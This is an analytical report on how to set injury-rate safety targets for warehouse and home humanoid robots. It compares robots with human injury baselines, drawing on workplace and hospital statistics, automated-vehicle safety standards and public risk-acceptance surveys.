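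A workable compromise is to offset the injuries robots cause only with injuries avoided among the workers who remain. Suppose the fleet takes over the heaviest lifting from the 500 remaining workers, and injuries from their own work fall from 4 a year to 2. The robots could then cause 2 days-away cases a year, or 0.5 per million robot-hours, without raising these workers' average risk. An operator could apply this limit alongside the net-harm limit, so that total injuries have to fall and the remaining workers are no worse off.

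### Injuries from robots so far

Comparing robots with the limits above requires a measured robot injury rate. Three American studies have counted injuries or deaths involving robots, but none provides such a rate.

The largest study is *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, by Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026). They searched the state insurer's claims for words such as "robot" and "cobot" and found 2,399 candidates. Three reviewers read the short description of each accident and confirmed 1,076 claims as robot-related. About 85% of these involved only medical care or at most seven days off work. Six claims for permanent total disability accounted for 49% of the $8.3 million total cost, and one claim was for a death.

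A claim can count as "robot-related" even if no robot hurt the worker. Of the 1,076 claims, 222 were for overexertion and similar injuries, for example from lifting robot parts or loading a machine. Another 114 were for falls, slips and trips, and 165 were for workers bumping into something. An object or piece of equipment hit the worker in 301 claims and trapped or crushed them in 144. Only these last two groups, about four in ten claims, clearly resemble the harm that a robot target is meant to limit, and some of them may not involve the robot itself. In at least 202 claims, the robot had no power at the time.

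Annual claims fell by 51% over the two decades, and Suresh and colleagues suggest that better safety standards may have helped. They cannot test this with their data, because they have no count of the robots in use and injuries of all kinds became less common over the same period.

*Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders, Şener and Chen, 2024) covers more serious injuries, using the reports that employers must send to OSHA, the federal safety regulator, after an amputation, the loss of an eye or a hospital admission. The reports included 77 robot accidents from 2015 to 2022. The 54 accidents with stationary robots caused 66 injuries, mainly finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso. The 23 with mobile robots caused 27 injuries, mainly fractures of the legs and feet. The mobile cases are closer to the accidents the tote-moving fleet might cause, although a falling humanoid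 could also hit someone's head.

*Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) found 41 deaths involving robots in the national census of work deaths. In 32 of them, the robot hit or trapped the person while moving under its own power. At least 24 happened during maintenance, often when someone was clearing a jam or tracing a fault. In one investigation Layne describes, a laser-guided forklift restarted and crushed a worker who was removing debris from it.

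| Study | Records | Period | Cases found | With mobile robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suresh and colleagues | Ohio compensation claims | 2001–2020 | 1,076 claims | 64 |
| Sanders and colleagues | Severe injury reports to OSHA | 2015–2022 | 77 accidents | 23 |
| Layne | National census of work deaths | 1992–2017 | 41 deaths | 7 |

All three counts are probably too low. The Ohio insurer does not cover most very large employers, which tend to insure themselves, and Layne thinks his limited list of search words missed some deaths. Even a complete count would not give a rate, because nobody recorded how many robots were running or for how long. The Ohio study could not calculate claims per worker either, because it lacked reliable employee numbers for some employers.

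Guessing the number of robot-hours does not help much. Ohio had about 54 claims a year. That would be 1.4 claims per million robot-hours if 10,000 robots had each run for 4,000 hours a year, but 0.3 if 30,000 robots had each run for 6,000 hours. These robot counts and hours are invented, and the studies do not show which set is closer to the truth.

Even the correct total would be misleading for humanoids. Layne notes that most of the deaths appear to involve traditional industrial robots, which spend most of their hours behind a fence with nobody in reach. Dividing injuries by all those hours gives a low rate that is a poor guide to the risk from a humanoid walking down a shared aisle. Robot-hours with a person within reach are a more useful denominator.

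Injuries should become easier to count because the Bureau of Labor Statistics' new classification has a code for injuries to which the failure of an autonomous or robotic system contributed. That code may not cover a robot that crushes a hand while working as its software directed. Operators will have to supply the hours, since their robots can log their own running time and, if their sensors are good enough, how much of it they spent near people.

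## Which humans the robot is compared with

The net-harm limit of 16 days-away cases a year for the tote-moving fleet is based on the average injury rate for American private industry, which covers accountants and receptionists as well as packers. A different comparison group would give a different limit, so whoever chooses the group can loosen or tighten the target without changing the robot.

### Positive risk balance

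Engineers who work on self-driving cars have argued for about a decade about which humans to compare the cars with, mostly under the name of positive risk balance, the promise that leads to the net-harm limit. The idea became prominent through the German Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), appointed by the transport minister. Under its second rule, licensing automated vehicles is justifiable only if it promises "at least a diminution in harm compared with human driving". Its third rule accepts risks that no available technology can remove, provided that the overall balance is positive.

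Neither rule specifies which human drivers to use for comparison. The second rule puts the protection of individuals above utilitarian considerations, so the commission does not seem to have considered a good overall outcome sufficient on its own.

*Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) defines positive risk balance a little more loosely, as a computer driver being at least as safe as a human one. A robot exactly as harmful as the workers it replaces would meet this definition but not the commission's, though nobody could measure injury rates precisely enough to confirm that the rates were equal.

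Standards for automated vehicles offer positive risk balance as an option. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without any part breaking, such as a sensor misreading the road. According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025), it lists positive risk balance beside three older rules for accepting risk. One of these is the French railway rule GAME, which requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as a comparable existing one. A newer specification, ISO/TS 5083 (ISO, 2025), was published in April 2025. It replaced *Road vehicles — Safety and cybersecurity for automated driving systems* (ISO, 2020), which had a clause headed "Positive risk balance and avoidance of unreasonable risk". DIN's contents list for the new specification labels "Quantitative risk balance" an "example solution", which suggests that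 manufacturers may use it but need not.

ISO 21448 also includes a worked example for automatic emergency braking. The system sometimes brakes needlessly, and the car behind may then hit the braking car. As Betschinske and colleagues describe the example, the engineer divides the total distance people drive in a year by the number of rear-end collisions to get the average distance between collisions. The system may brake needlessly at most once per that average distance. To be safe, the engineer uses a high estimate of the distance driven and a low estimate of the collisions, and can add a safety factor.

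The example sets a very strict standard because it compares a machine's failures with human harm, and most needless braking hurts nobody. American warehouses have 22 injuries per million hours worked, or about one every 45,000 hours. By the same method, a robot could drop a tote only once every 45,000 hours. Each robot in the hypothetical fleet drops one every 100 hours, about 450 times the allowed rate, although only one drop in 2,000 injures anyone.

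### What each reference group does to the target

The Bureau of Labor Statistics and the National Safety Council publish rates for several groups that a robot maker might choose for comparison. The last column of the table applies each rate to the fleet's 4 million hours a year.

| American reference group | Harm | Published rate | In 4 million hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| All private industry | Injury | 2.2 per 100 FTE | 44 |
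| Warehousing and storage | Injury | 4.4 per 100 FTE | 88 |
| All workers | Death | 3.3 per 100,000 FTE | One in 15 years |
| Drivers of forklifts and similar vehicles | Death | 5.0 per 100,000 FTE | One in 10 years |
| Hand freight and stock movers | Death | 5.4 per 100,000 FTE | One in 9 years |
| Transportation and warehousing (preventable deaths) | Death | 11.1 per 100,000 FTE | One in 4½ years |
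| Occupation that includes lorry drivers | Death | 25.7 per 100,000 FTE | One in 2 years |

The allowance for injuries varies by a factor of two, and the allowance for deaths by a factor of nearly eight, depending on which workers the robot is compared with. Targets are looser when the comparison group does more dangerous work, so a company gains by claiming that its robots replace dangerous work.

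The injury rate for **all workers** is based on the most data but is the least relevant to handling totes. It gives the fleet a target twice as strict as the warehousing rate would. A regulator might accept that strictness as a margin of safety, but it results only from the mix of jobs in the average. For a robot that replaced office cleaners, the same average might well be too loose.

**Workers in the same occupation or industry** are the natural comparison for net harm, because theirs are the injuries the robots would prevent. Their injury rate is a worse guide to how much workers endanger each other. If much of the gap between 44 and 88 comes from strained backs, warehouse workers may be no more dangerous to their colleagues than other workers are to theirs.

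**The same site and task** gives the fairest comparison. Suppose that people in a warehouse chain spend 60% of their hours on open floor, where they have 10 injuries per million hours, and 40% in narrow aisles, where they have 40. Their average is 22. If the robots spend 90% of their hours on open floor, people doing that mix of work would have only 13 injuries per million hours. A fleet with 18 would look safer than the average worker but be more dangerous than people doing the same job. Operators will presumably start robots in the easier areas, so comparing them with the average worker is likely to favour the robots.

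Injury rates by task are hard to get because injury logs do not record the hours spent on each task, and a single warehouse has too few injuries a year to calculate a rate for each one. A large employer could combine data from its sites and reconstruct the hours from shift schedules, but a small one could not.

Trained and rested workers set a higher standard than the workforce as a whole. The American injury report form asks when the worker was hired and when the shift began, so an employer that also has payroll hours could calculate separate rates for new or tired workers. Suppose new workers did 20% of the hours and were injured at three times the rate of the others. The experienced workers' rate would then be about 16 injuries per million hours, compared with 22 for the whole workforce. A robot fleet with a rate of 18 would do worse than the experienced workers but better than the warehouse's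 actual workforce. Whether to reject it depends on whether the baseline is meant to describe what would happen without the robots or how people ought to work.

If the robot is compared with the best performers, picking them from injury records mostly selects for luck. Among 100 equally safe warehouses, each with an expected 4.4 injuries a year, about one will have no injuries in a given year, and about seven will have at most one. A target based on the top few would require a safety level that none of the warehouses has. Using several years of records from the same sites would reduce the problem.

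**People already helped by guards and sensors** are a relevant comparison when an operator modernises a building while bringing in robots. Suppose better lighting and sensors at blind corners would by themselves cut injuries from 22 to 16 per million hours, and the rate after the robots arrive is 19. The operator can report an improvement of 3, although modernisation alone would have achieved 6.

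Koopman and Widen use the term "risk subsidy" for cases where safety equipment offsets the extra risk of automation. They cite an analysis of early users of one driving-automation feature, whose adjusted crash rate was 11% higher with the feature on than off. The cars still compared well with the American fleet as a whole, which on average had less safety equipment. It seems right to compare robots with people who have the same equipment, at least where the employer could afford to install it without the robots.

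### How Waymo's researchers match people to cars

Road vehicles are the best precedent for comparing a robot with humans who do the same task in the same place, because human death rates vary by type of road. Koopman and Widen report that in Pennsylvania the most dangerous type of road has about five times as many deaths per mile as the safest. A robotaxi that drove only on the safest type could have several times the death rate of human drivers there and still beat the state average.

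Researchers at Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, have built human benchmarks meant to reflect the conditions in which its taxis drive. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues point out that public crash reports on automated vehicles omit the miles driven, so they are not enough to calculate a crash rate. Waymo has mileage data for its own taxis, and for human drivers its researchers have used police crash records and mileage estimates from the counties where the taxis run. They counted only passenger vehicles and left out freeways, which the taxis at first did not use. They also raised the human crash count to allow for crashes not reported to the police.

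Comparing robotaxis with human drivers in the same county is still imprecise, because robotaxis spend a larger share of their time in dense city centres, where there are more crashes per mile. The researchers have therefore divided the map into small areas and weighted each area's human crash rate by the share of Waymo's miles driven there. The calculation is the same as for the open floor and narrow aisles in the warehouse example, but here it raises the human rate instead of lowering it.

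Matching by place does not account for differences between vehicles or drivers. A new taxi with modern brakes is still compared with an ageing fleet, and the human rate still includes drunk drivers. Koopman and Widen treat whether to exclude drunk drivers as a policy decision. Koopman and Wagner (2020) also mention unimpaired drivers as a possible comparison in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*.

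### The careful and competent driver

Regulators have also tried describing a good driver instead of averaging real ones. UN Regulation 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver steering. According to Cieslik, Expósito Jiménez and colleagues (2023), in *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks*, the regulation includes a model of a competent and careful human driver, which Japan's delegation proposed. The model separates crashes that a driver could foresee and prevent from those that nobody could. The model driver has a fixed reaction time and braking ability. A tester can then simulate a car cutting in at various distances, and the automated system has to avoid every crash that the model driver would have avoided.

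Suppose a warehouse robot is compared with an attentive worker who carries a tote at 1.2 metres a second, takes 0.7 seconds to react and needs another half metre to stop. She travels about 1.3 metres before stopping. If a colleague steps out two metres ahead of her, she can avoid the collision, so a robot should as well. If the colleague steps out one metre ahead, she cannot stop in time, so a collision at that distance would not count as careless on the robot's part, though it would still count as an injury.

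Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles aimed at making authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and at making roads in Great Britain safer than they would be without the vehicles. The wording of the first aim resembles the British legal definition of careless driving, which is driving below the standard of a competent and careful driver. Vehicles slightly less safe than a careful driver could still make the roads safer by replacing drunk and tired drivers, but they would not meet the first aim.

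*A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) compares the UN regulation with the European Union's Regulation 2022/1426 on automated vehicles. Both use human driving as the baseline, but only the EU text ties the criteria for acceptable risk to the conditions in which the particular system will operate.

### What carries over to a warehouse

The matching method needs almost no change for warehouse robots. An operator can divide a warehouse into zones, as Waymo's researchers divide a city, and weight the human injury rate in each zone by the hours robots work there. The two-part British test also works well for robots. The fleet would have to reduce total injuries, and no robot should take an action that a careful worker would have avoided.

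A human benchmark is harder to set for warehouse work than for driving. Police record crashes on public roads and governments estimate the traffic, while a warehouse's injury records belong to the employer, which also wants the robots approved. Driving also has a licence test, a written code and many court cases on carelessness, whereas carrying a tote requires no licence. A panel of experienced packers could describe what a careful colleague would do, perhaps from recordings of near misses, but its standard would be much vaguer than the highway code.

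The biggest difference between robotaxis and humanoids is who can get hurt. A driverless taxi still carries passengers who can be injured in a crash, so Waymo's researchers can count crashes in much the same way for robotaxis and human drivers. A humanoid carries nobody and can't suffer injuries such as back strain, so even a perfectly matched human injury rate gives only a net-harm limit. The operator still needs the separate limit for harm to other people.

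### Objections to the human baseline

Koopman is a persistent critic of using positive risk balance alone. He and Widen call it necessary but insufficient, because total harm can fall while some of it moves to people who had little of it before. In *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman imagines American road deaths falling from about 40,000 a year to 10,000, with all 10,000 being children hit in school crossings by speeding robotaxis that ran red lights. He does not expect this to happen, but uses it to show that people care about more than the total.

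The fleet has a milder version of the problem, because total injuries fall but the remaining workers face more risk than before. The extra risk could be concentrated among a few of them. If all 7 days-away injuries a year from dropped totes happened to 50 cleaners who crouch at the lowest shelves, each would have a 14% chance of one every year.

One reply is to give each exposed group its own limit. Koopman and Widen cite a European Commission ethics report under which no category of road user should face more harm than before. The German commission goes further for software that has to choose between unavoidable injuries, accepting programming that minimises the number of victims only if it reduces every road user's risk equally. It compares this to compulsory vaccination, where nobody knows in advance who will suffer the rare side effects.

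Separate limits for each group of workers are sensible but hard to check. At the average rate, 50 cleaners have 0.4 days-away cases a year, so if the robots doubled their risk, it would take years to notice. An operator can detect seven injuries concentrated among 50 people, but to catch smaller increases it has to track where the robots drop things and who is usually there.

A second objection is that robots make mistakes people would not make. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) describes a robotaxi that drove into the back of an articulated bus because its software had tracked the front half and ignored the back. Another robotaxi stopped after hitting a pedestrian, lost track of the person and then pulled over, dragging the pedestrian underneath.

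A count of injuries should ignore how strange the cause was, because a broken wrist is the same injury whatever caused it. Koopman and Widen concede that human drivers make every type of mistake on their list. But strange failures also create practical risks that show up late in the count. People who work near forklifts stay safe partly because they can guess what the driver will do next. When a colleague struggles with a heavy tote, others see it and step back, but a robot may give no sign before its grip fails. Odd mistakes also suggest a gap in what the robot has learned, which may produce new kinds of accident. Investigators should therefore look at each injury that a careful worker would have avoided, even when the total is well below the limit.

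Koopman proposes treating safety as a list of constraints. A machine must meet all of them, and doing very well on one cannot make up for failing another. One constraint is positive risk balance. Others are that no identifiable group bears substantially more risk, that the vehicle obeys the road rules unless it has a good reason not to, and that it does nothing that would count as negligence in a human driver.

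The weakness of this approach is that each added constraint can block a machine that would prevent injuries. If a fleet would halve the injuries in a warehouse but slightly raise the risk for visiting lorry drivers, strictly applying the constraints keeps the robots out and the injuries continue. It seems better to give the operator a set time to fix a breach when total injuries are clearly falling, for example by moving the lorry drivers' waiting area. Careless behaviour doesn't need this allowance, because the operator can usually stop it by taking the robots off that task.

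The human baseline also changes over time. If warehouse injury rates fell by 3% a year, 22 injuries per million hours would become about 16 after ten years. A fleet that met its target with 18 injuries per million hours would be more dangerous than human workers by the seventh year, even if its own rate stayed the same. If the baseline comes from the latest injury records, the fleet can also lower it by taking over the heaviest lifting, which leaves people with lighter jobs and fewer injuries. Eventually, too few people may do the original job to measure its injury rate.

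A fixed baseline avoids this but lets robots fall behind the safety improvements that people would have made anyway. A reasonable compromise is to set the baseline from pre-robot records when a robot model is approved, then review it every few years against similar sites that still use people. New models would have to meet the latest figure.

Human performance may also be too low a bar. Tingvall argues in *The Concept of “Acceptable Risk” Applied to Road Safety Risk Level* that roads would have to be 100 to 1,000 times safer to match the levels of risk that people accept in other settings. One of his reasons is that road users are mostly passive, with their safety determined by the system. The same is true of a warehouse packer whose employer brings in robots. His factor does not transfer to warehouses, but a comparison with existing workers can only establish that robots are no worse than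 those workers, not that current injury rates are acceptable.

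## Household accident statistics for domestic robots

The warehouse baselines rely on employers' records of injuries and hours worked. Companies also plan to sell humanoid robots to households, where nobody keeps such records. A human baseline for a robot that cooks or cleans therefore has to come from two surveys designed for other purposes. One collects injury reports from hospitals, and the other records how people say they spent the previous day.

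### How American hospitals count home injuries

The main source of injury counts is the National Electronic Injury Surveillance System (NEISS), which the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) runs. A sample of hospitals reports every emergency-department visit connected with a consumer product, and the agency weights each case to estimate a national total. For 2024, CPSC sampled 100 hospitals, of which 77 reported.

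Each record gives the patient's age and sex, the diagnosis, the injured part of the body, where the injury happened, whether it was work-related or deliberate, and whether the hospital admitted the patient, according to *Comparing Musculoskeletal Injuries across Dance and Gymnastics in Adolescent Females*, a study that uses the data. Records also contain product codes (up to three per injury since 2019) and a short written account.

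The codes classify objects, so they do not directly count the injuries from a chore. CPSC's *National Electronic Injury Surveillance System (NEISS)* gives the example of people who hurt themselves on a bicycle while eating. Bicycles have a code but eating does not, so an analyst has to search the written accounts. Cooking injuries pose the same problem because they are spread across knives, ovens, pans and wet floors.

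*Consumer Product-Related Injuries and Deaths in the United States* (Schroeder, 2026) estimates that emergency departments treated 15.1 million injuries related to consumer products in 2024. Including injuries treated in doctors' offices and elsewhere, which CPSC estimates with a model, the total is 38.8 million. Schroeder warns that the products did not necessarily cause the injuries, and many of the injuries happened on sports fields. The National Safety Council estimates that 30.2 million injuries in the home needed medical attention, or one for every 11 Americans.

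NEISS misses injuries that people treat themselves, and it no longer covers most injuries that don't involve a product. Until 2025, some of its hospitals recorded every injury for a programme supported by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Carrier Management (2025) reported that staff cuts at the CDC ended the programme. This is a loss for robot makers because the closest human equivalent of a robot bumping into somebody is probably two people colliding in a hallway, which involves no product.

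Pallett, Sutherland and colleagues (2014), in *A cross-sectional study of knife injuries at a London major trauma centre*, noted that the UK had no national recording system for knife injuries, so they counted cases at one hospital. Patients described 49% of the 938 cases in 2011 as accidents and 44% as assaults. Counts of knife injuries are therefore a poor measure of kitchen accidents unless they exclude assaults.

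### A worked example: an hour of cooking

In 2024, American emergency departments treated about 410,000 injuries involving knives, 58,000 involving ranges and ovens, and 72,000 involving small kitchen appliances. Knives accounted for about three quarters of these 540,000 injuries.

The hours come from a telephone survey in which people aged 15 and over describe the previous day. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Time spent in detailed primary activities* gives an average of 0.71 hours a day in 2025 for preparing food and cleaning up afterwards. CPSC's population rates imply about 278 million people in that age range, so:

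278 million people × 0.71 hours × 365 days = 72 billion hours

540,000 injuries ÷ 72 billion hours = 7.5 injuries per million hours

People who cooked for 4 million hours, the warehouse fleet's yearly total, would make about 30 visits to an emergency department. This estimate depends on several assumptions, and the table shows how it changes when each one is varied separately.

| Change to the calculation | Injuries per million hours |
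|---|---|
| Starting estimate | 7.5 |
| Count only half the knife injuries, because people also open parcels with knives | 4.7 |
| Add a fifth to the hours, for cooking done alongside something else | 6.3 |
| Add falls on floors and stairs, in proportion to waking hours spent cooking | 9.5 |
| Count only the hours of preparing food, without washing up | 9.5 |
| Include injuries treated outside emergency departments | 14 |

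The result is about 4 with both reductions and about 25 with all three increases. Sampling error in the hospital data has a much smaller effect, roughly 20% either way for a single product group. The choice of which kind of treatment to count makes the biggest difference in the table.

The one-fifth added to the cooking hours is a guess. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2026) records only each respondent's main activity, so an hour of cooking in front of the television may count as television. The survey is also missing six weeks of diaries because of the government shutdown in autumn 2025, but this probably has little effect on the cooking estimate.

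Cleaning is harder to estimate. Cleaning products and equipment were involved in about 96,000 emergency-department injuries, and Americans spend 33 billion hours a year cleaning indoors, which gives 2.9 injuries per million hours. That rate leaves out injuries such as falling off a stool while dusting. If a fifth of the 275,000 ladder and stool injuries happened during cleaning, the rate would rise to 4.5. An analyst could replace that guess with an estimate by reading a sample of the written accounts of those injuries.

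### Why the comparison fits badly

Most of the 7.5 injuries per million hours of cooking are probably cooks cutting themselves, so, as in the warehouse, the figure is a guide to the harm a robot could prevent rather than the harm people do to others. The ages of the injured offer a rough way to separate injuries to cooks from injuries to others. Children under five had about 11,800 of the injuries from ovens and small appliances, and few of them were likely to have been cooking. Their rate was 0.16 injuries per million hours of cooking, about a fiftieth of the total.

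The true rate for small children is probably higher, because they also pull pans and hot drinks onto themselves. Children's Safety Network's *Non-Fatal Burn Injuries in U.S. Infants, Children, and Adolescents* (2025) reports over 74,000 accidental burns a year from all consumer products among people aged 19 and under. Children are also often nearby when adults do chores. Adults living with a child under 13 spend 1.2 hours a day on household activities with a child in their care.

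Deaths at home are an even worse guide. The National Safety Council puts preventable home deaths in 2024 at 107,800, including 58,300 from poisoning, mostly drug overdoses, and 32,500 from falls. Schroeder's count for 2023 covers only deaths related to consumer products, and falls make up 70% of its 59,900, mainly among older people. About 800 deaths are in the categories closest to what a robot might do, which are being struck by something, caught in something or hurt by machinery. The overall home death rate is 31.7 per 100,000 people a year, more than 100 times the rate for those categories.

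Homes also lack the supervision that a warehouse provides. A shift manager can stop a robot that is behaving oddly, but a home robot may be running while its owner is asleep or while only a young child is awake. Mint's *All alone with a robot*, an opinion column, describes a humanoid at the 2026 World Robot Conference in Beijing that lost its remote connection, collapsed and kept jerking on the floor until staff pinned it down and switched it off. A robot that failed this way at home could fall on an 85-year-old who lives alone and probably could not restrain it or switch it off.

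Consent to risk also differs between homes and workplaces. The adult who buys the robot has accepted some risk, but a grandmother who lives in the house or a neighbour's child who visits may not have. A household can't train every visitor the way a warehouse employer can train everyone who works near the machines.

### A limit for each group

These differences suggest setting separate injury limits for each group of people a robot might hurt. Suppose a home robot works two hours a day, or 730 hours a year, and mostly cooks. The limits below count injuries that lead to an emergency department visit.

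An adult who chose the robot and no longer cooks avoids about 7 injuries per million hours. A net-harm limit is defensible here because the same person takes the risk and gets the benefit. The limit is only an upper bound, because being knocked over by a 66 kg machine is worse than cutting a finger.

Ovens and small appliances cause about 64 injuries per 100,000 children under five each year. Spread over 730 hours, that is 0.9 per million hours in a home with one small child. This is higher than the 0.16 above because most cooking happens in homes without small children. The robot's allowance should be below 0.9, since a hot oven can still injure a child when a robot uses it. If the robot prevents a quarter of these injuries, for example by closing oven doors, it could cause about 0.2 per million hours without adding to the child's risk.

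The hours used to calculate the injury rate for this limit must come only from homes with small children. If one customer in five has a small child, a robot that injures children at a rate of 0.8 per million hours in those homes would have a rate of 0.16 across all customers and appear to be within the limit.

Older residents are a harder case because they already fall so often. Each year, 2.3% of Americans aged 65 and over go to an emergency department with injuries involving floors or stairs. If robots were allowed to add a tenth to that rate, they would cause 3 injuries per million robot-hours. With 4 million robot-hours a year across about 5,500 homes, each with one older resident, robots would cause about 13 such falls on top of the 126 that would happen anyway. Nobody would notice the increase from the total, because a count of 126 typically varies by about 11 through chance alone.

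A limit of 1% of existing falls, or 0.3 per million robot-hours, seems more sensible, though the choice of 1% is a judgement. Checking it means examining each fall, with the help of the robot's sensor logs, to see whether the robot was involved. A robot might also prevent falls by fetching things or picking up loose rugs, which are involved in 124,000 emergency-department injuries a year among older Americans. A maker that wants credit for preventing falls should have to compare similar homes with and without the robot.

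Visitors have no baseline injury rate because hospital records do not separate them from residents. They could share the children's limit, which may have to apply to everyone within a robot's reach anyway. Mondaq's *Humanoid Robots In The Home* lists an inability to reliably distinguish a child from an adult among the limitations that makers should warn buyers about, and a robot with that limitation has to treat everyone as a child.

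| Person at risk | Human rate used | Possible limit per million robot-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Adult who chose the robot | 7 cooking injuries per million hours | Below 7 |
| Child under five | 64 oven and appliance injuries per 100,000 a year | 0.2 |
| Resident aged 65 or over | 2,293 floor and stair injuries per 100,000 a year | 0.3 |
| Visitor | None available | 0.2 |

### The standard for home robots

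The relevant international standard is ISO 13482, whose 2014 edition covers personal care robots. Work on its replacement began in November 2021, according to DIN's register entry *Robotics*. The replacement covers service robots in homes and businesses, but not industrial or medical robots. ISO registered the final draft for formal approval in July 2025, and ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* still listed it at that stage in June 2026.

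According to its abstract, the new edition covers physical contact between people and robots and adds material on functional safety, the reliability of the parts that prevent harm. The abstract mentions no limit on injuries per hour. ISO is writing a separate standard for robots that may topple, but it covers only workplaces where the public has little or no access, so it excludes two-legged home robots.

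ISO also has a working draft of requirements common to industrial and service robots, *Robotics — Safety requirements*. Its scope notes that people of "any age or ability" can use service robots, which rules out a target based on healthy adults alone.

### Humanoids in homes so far

Few humanoids seem to be doing housework yet, though accounts differ. Mondaq's July 2026 article says that many of the new models are consumer products already in use in homes, and mentions Figure's home tests, which began in late 2025, and the Unitree R1, on sale for $4,900. In October, Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* more cautiously described 1X's NEO, at $20,000 or $499 a month, as available to pre-order, with American deliveries due to start in 2026. It treated these as company plans rather than evidence of widespread use.

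The robotics company Figure reported in September that its robots completed 56% of trials in 30 homes they had not trained in. The tasks included tidying living rooms and making beds, and a trial counted as completed only if the robot finished the whole task. ZDNet Korea reported in April, citing Stanford University's AI Index, that robots safely completed about 12% of household tasks in real homes, compared with 89.4% in simulation. The tasks differ, so the two results do not show how fast robots improved. Neither result is an injury rate, but the gap between simulation and real homes is a reason to distrust safety claims based mainly on simulated kitchens.

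Remote operation also makes injury records harder to interpret. Mondaq reports that NEO is 60–70% autonomous, with a person in a headset handling the rest. If that person takes over difficult tasks, such as carrying a hot pan past a toddler, the injury record partly reflects the operator's care, so makers should log injuries and hours separately for autonomous and remote operation.

The incidents in press reports from 2025 and 2026 happened in public places. Mint mentions a humanoid that kicked a small child during a performance in China and another that danced out of control in a restaurant, and reports no injury from either. Nobody publishes how many hours robots operate in homes or workplaces.

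Hospital data would be slow to fill this gap. Each floor or stair injury in the 2024 NEISS sample represented about 42 nationally, so if home robots sent 50 Americans to emergency departments in a year, the sample would contain about one of them. A replacement, NEISS-R, should be fully in place by early 2027, according to CPSC (2026). Foley & Lardner's *CPSC Announces Updated National Electronic Injury Surveillance System* says NEISS-R will raise the number of records from about 400,000 a year to 2 million, which might increase that one case to six. Analysts could identify these cases only if the hospital's notes mention the robot.

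## How much safer than people the public wants machines to be

Surveys suggest that most people want machines to be several times safer than humans, so matching the human injury rate may not be enough. A regulator can include this preference in a target by dividing the human rate by a chosen number, called the multiplier. With a multiplier of 5, a human rate of 4 cases involving days away from work per million hours becomes a target of 0.8.

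### Chosen and imposed risks

Research on the question goes back to Chauncey Starr, an engineering dean at the University of California, Los Angeles. He argued in *Science* in 1969 that the technologies a society already uses show how much risk it accepts. If people have balanced the risks and benefits of those technologies sensibly, a new one is acceptable when it is no more dangerous than an old one with similar benefits. Starr counted about four deaths a year for every million-kilowatt conventional power station and used that number to judge nuclear plants. Setting a robot's target from the injury rate of human packers follows the same reasoning.

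Starr also concluded that people accept roughly 1,000 times as much risk from activities they choose, such as skiing, as from risks that others impose on them. A packer whose employer puts a humanoid in her aisle has not chosen that risk. But Starr's figure concerned deaths, and it is too crude to use in a warehouse. Dividing the fleet's 16 days-away cases a year by 1,000 would allow one case in about 60 years, and the forklifts in the same buildings very likely cause cases far more often.

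In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and three colleagues asked volunteers to rate 30 activities and technologies on nine characteristics, such as whether people take the risk voluntarily and whether skill helps them avoid it. The ratings fell into two groups, which the researchers called dread risk and unknown risk. A humanoid in a shared aisle scores badly on several of the characteristics because it is new and the people near it can't control it. Dread is strongest for accidents that could kill many people at once, and a robot dropping a tote will not cause one.

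Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable*, repeated the study with 83 Americans recruited online in 2013. For each activity, participants said whether the present risk of death was acceptable and, if not, how many times safer or riskier it should be. People who had first rated the benefits of each activity wanted motor vehicles to be 4.7 times safer, while people who had first rated the risks wanted them to be 7.9 times safer. Because these answers were about ordinary vehicles, part of the public demand for very safe self-driving cars may be a demand for safer cars in general.

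The numbers are rough, because the two groups answered the same question about the same cars and differed by a factor of 1.7. They also thought the risk from handguns was about right but skiing should be 7 to 12 times safer.

### Four to five times as safe

In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, Liu, Yang and Xu (2019) surveyed 499 people in China and concluded that self-driving cars would have to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones. In *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, Liu, Wang and Vincent extended the survey to 549 people in South Korea. In both countries, about half the respondents considered human-driven cars and the rest considered self-driving ones.

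Respondents read statements giving the risk of a traffic death, an injury or property damage, such as one death a year for every 10,000 people. They rated each risk on a four-step scale from "never accept" to "fully accept". For each type of car, the researchers fitted a curve to the share of people who accepted each level of risk, then used the curve to find the risk that a given share would accept. Half the Korean respondents accepted 10 deaths per million people a year from human-driven cars, but only 2.2 from self-driving ones.

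Averaged over several acceptance rates, the ratios for deaths were 5.5 in South Korea and 4.7 in China, while the ratios for injuries were 4.0 and 2.4. If car survey results also apply to robots, a target for days-away cases should use a multiplier closer to 3 than to 5.

The researchers inferred the four- to fivefold safety ratio for self-driving cars from two curves, and nobody in these surveys stated it directly. The ratio depends on how steeply acceptance falls as risk rises. If acceptance is 10 percentage points lower for self-driving cars at any given risk, and drops by 15 points for each tenfold increase in risk, the multiplier is 4.6. If people responded more strongly to the numbers and acceptance dropped by 30 points, the multiplier would be only 2.2.

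There is good reason to think people pay too little attention to differences between very small risks. *Risk Within Reason* notes that individuals have great difficulty telling a risk of one in 10 million from one of one in 100,000. This confusion flattens the curves of acceptance against risk for both people and machines, and inflates estimates of how many times safer the public wants machines to be.

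The answers also can't be taken literally as limits. The real death rate on South Korean roads was eight times what half the Korean respondents accepted from human drivers, and in China it was about 90 times. Most of the respondents presumably still travel by road. The ratio between the death rates accepted for the two types of car may still be valid if both groups of respondents were equally unrealistic.

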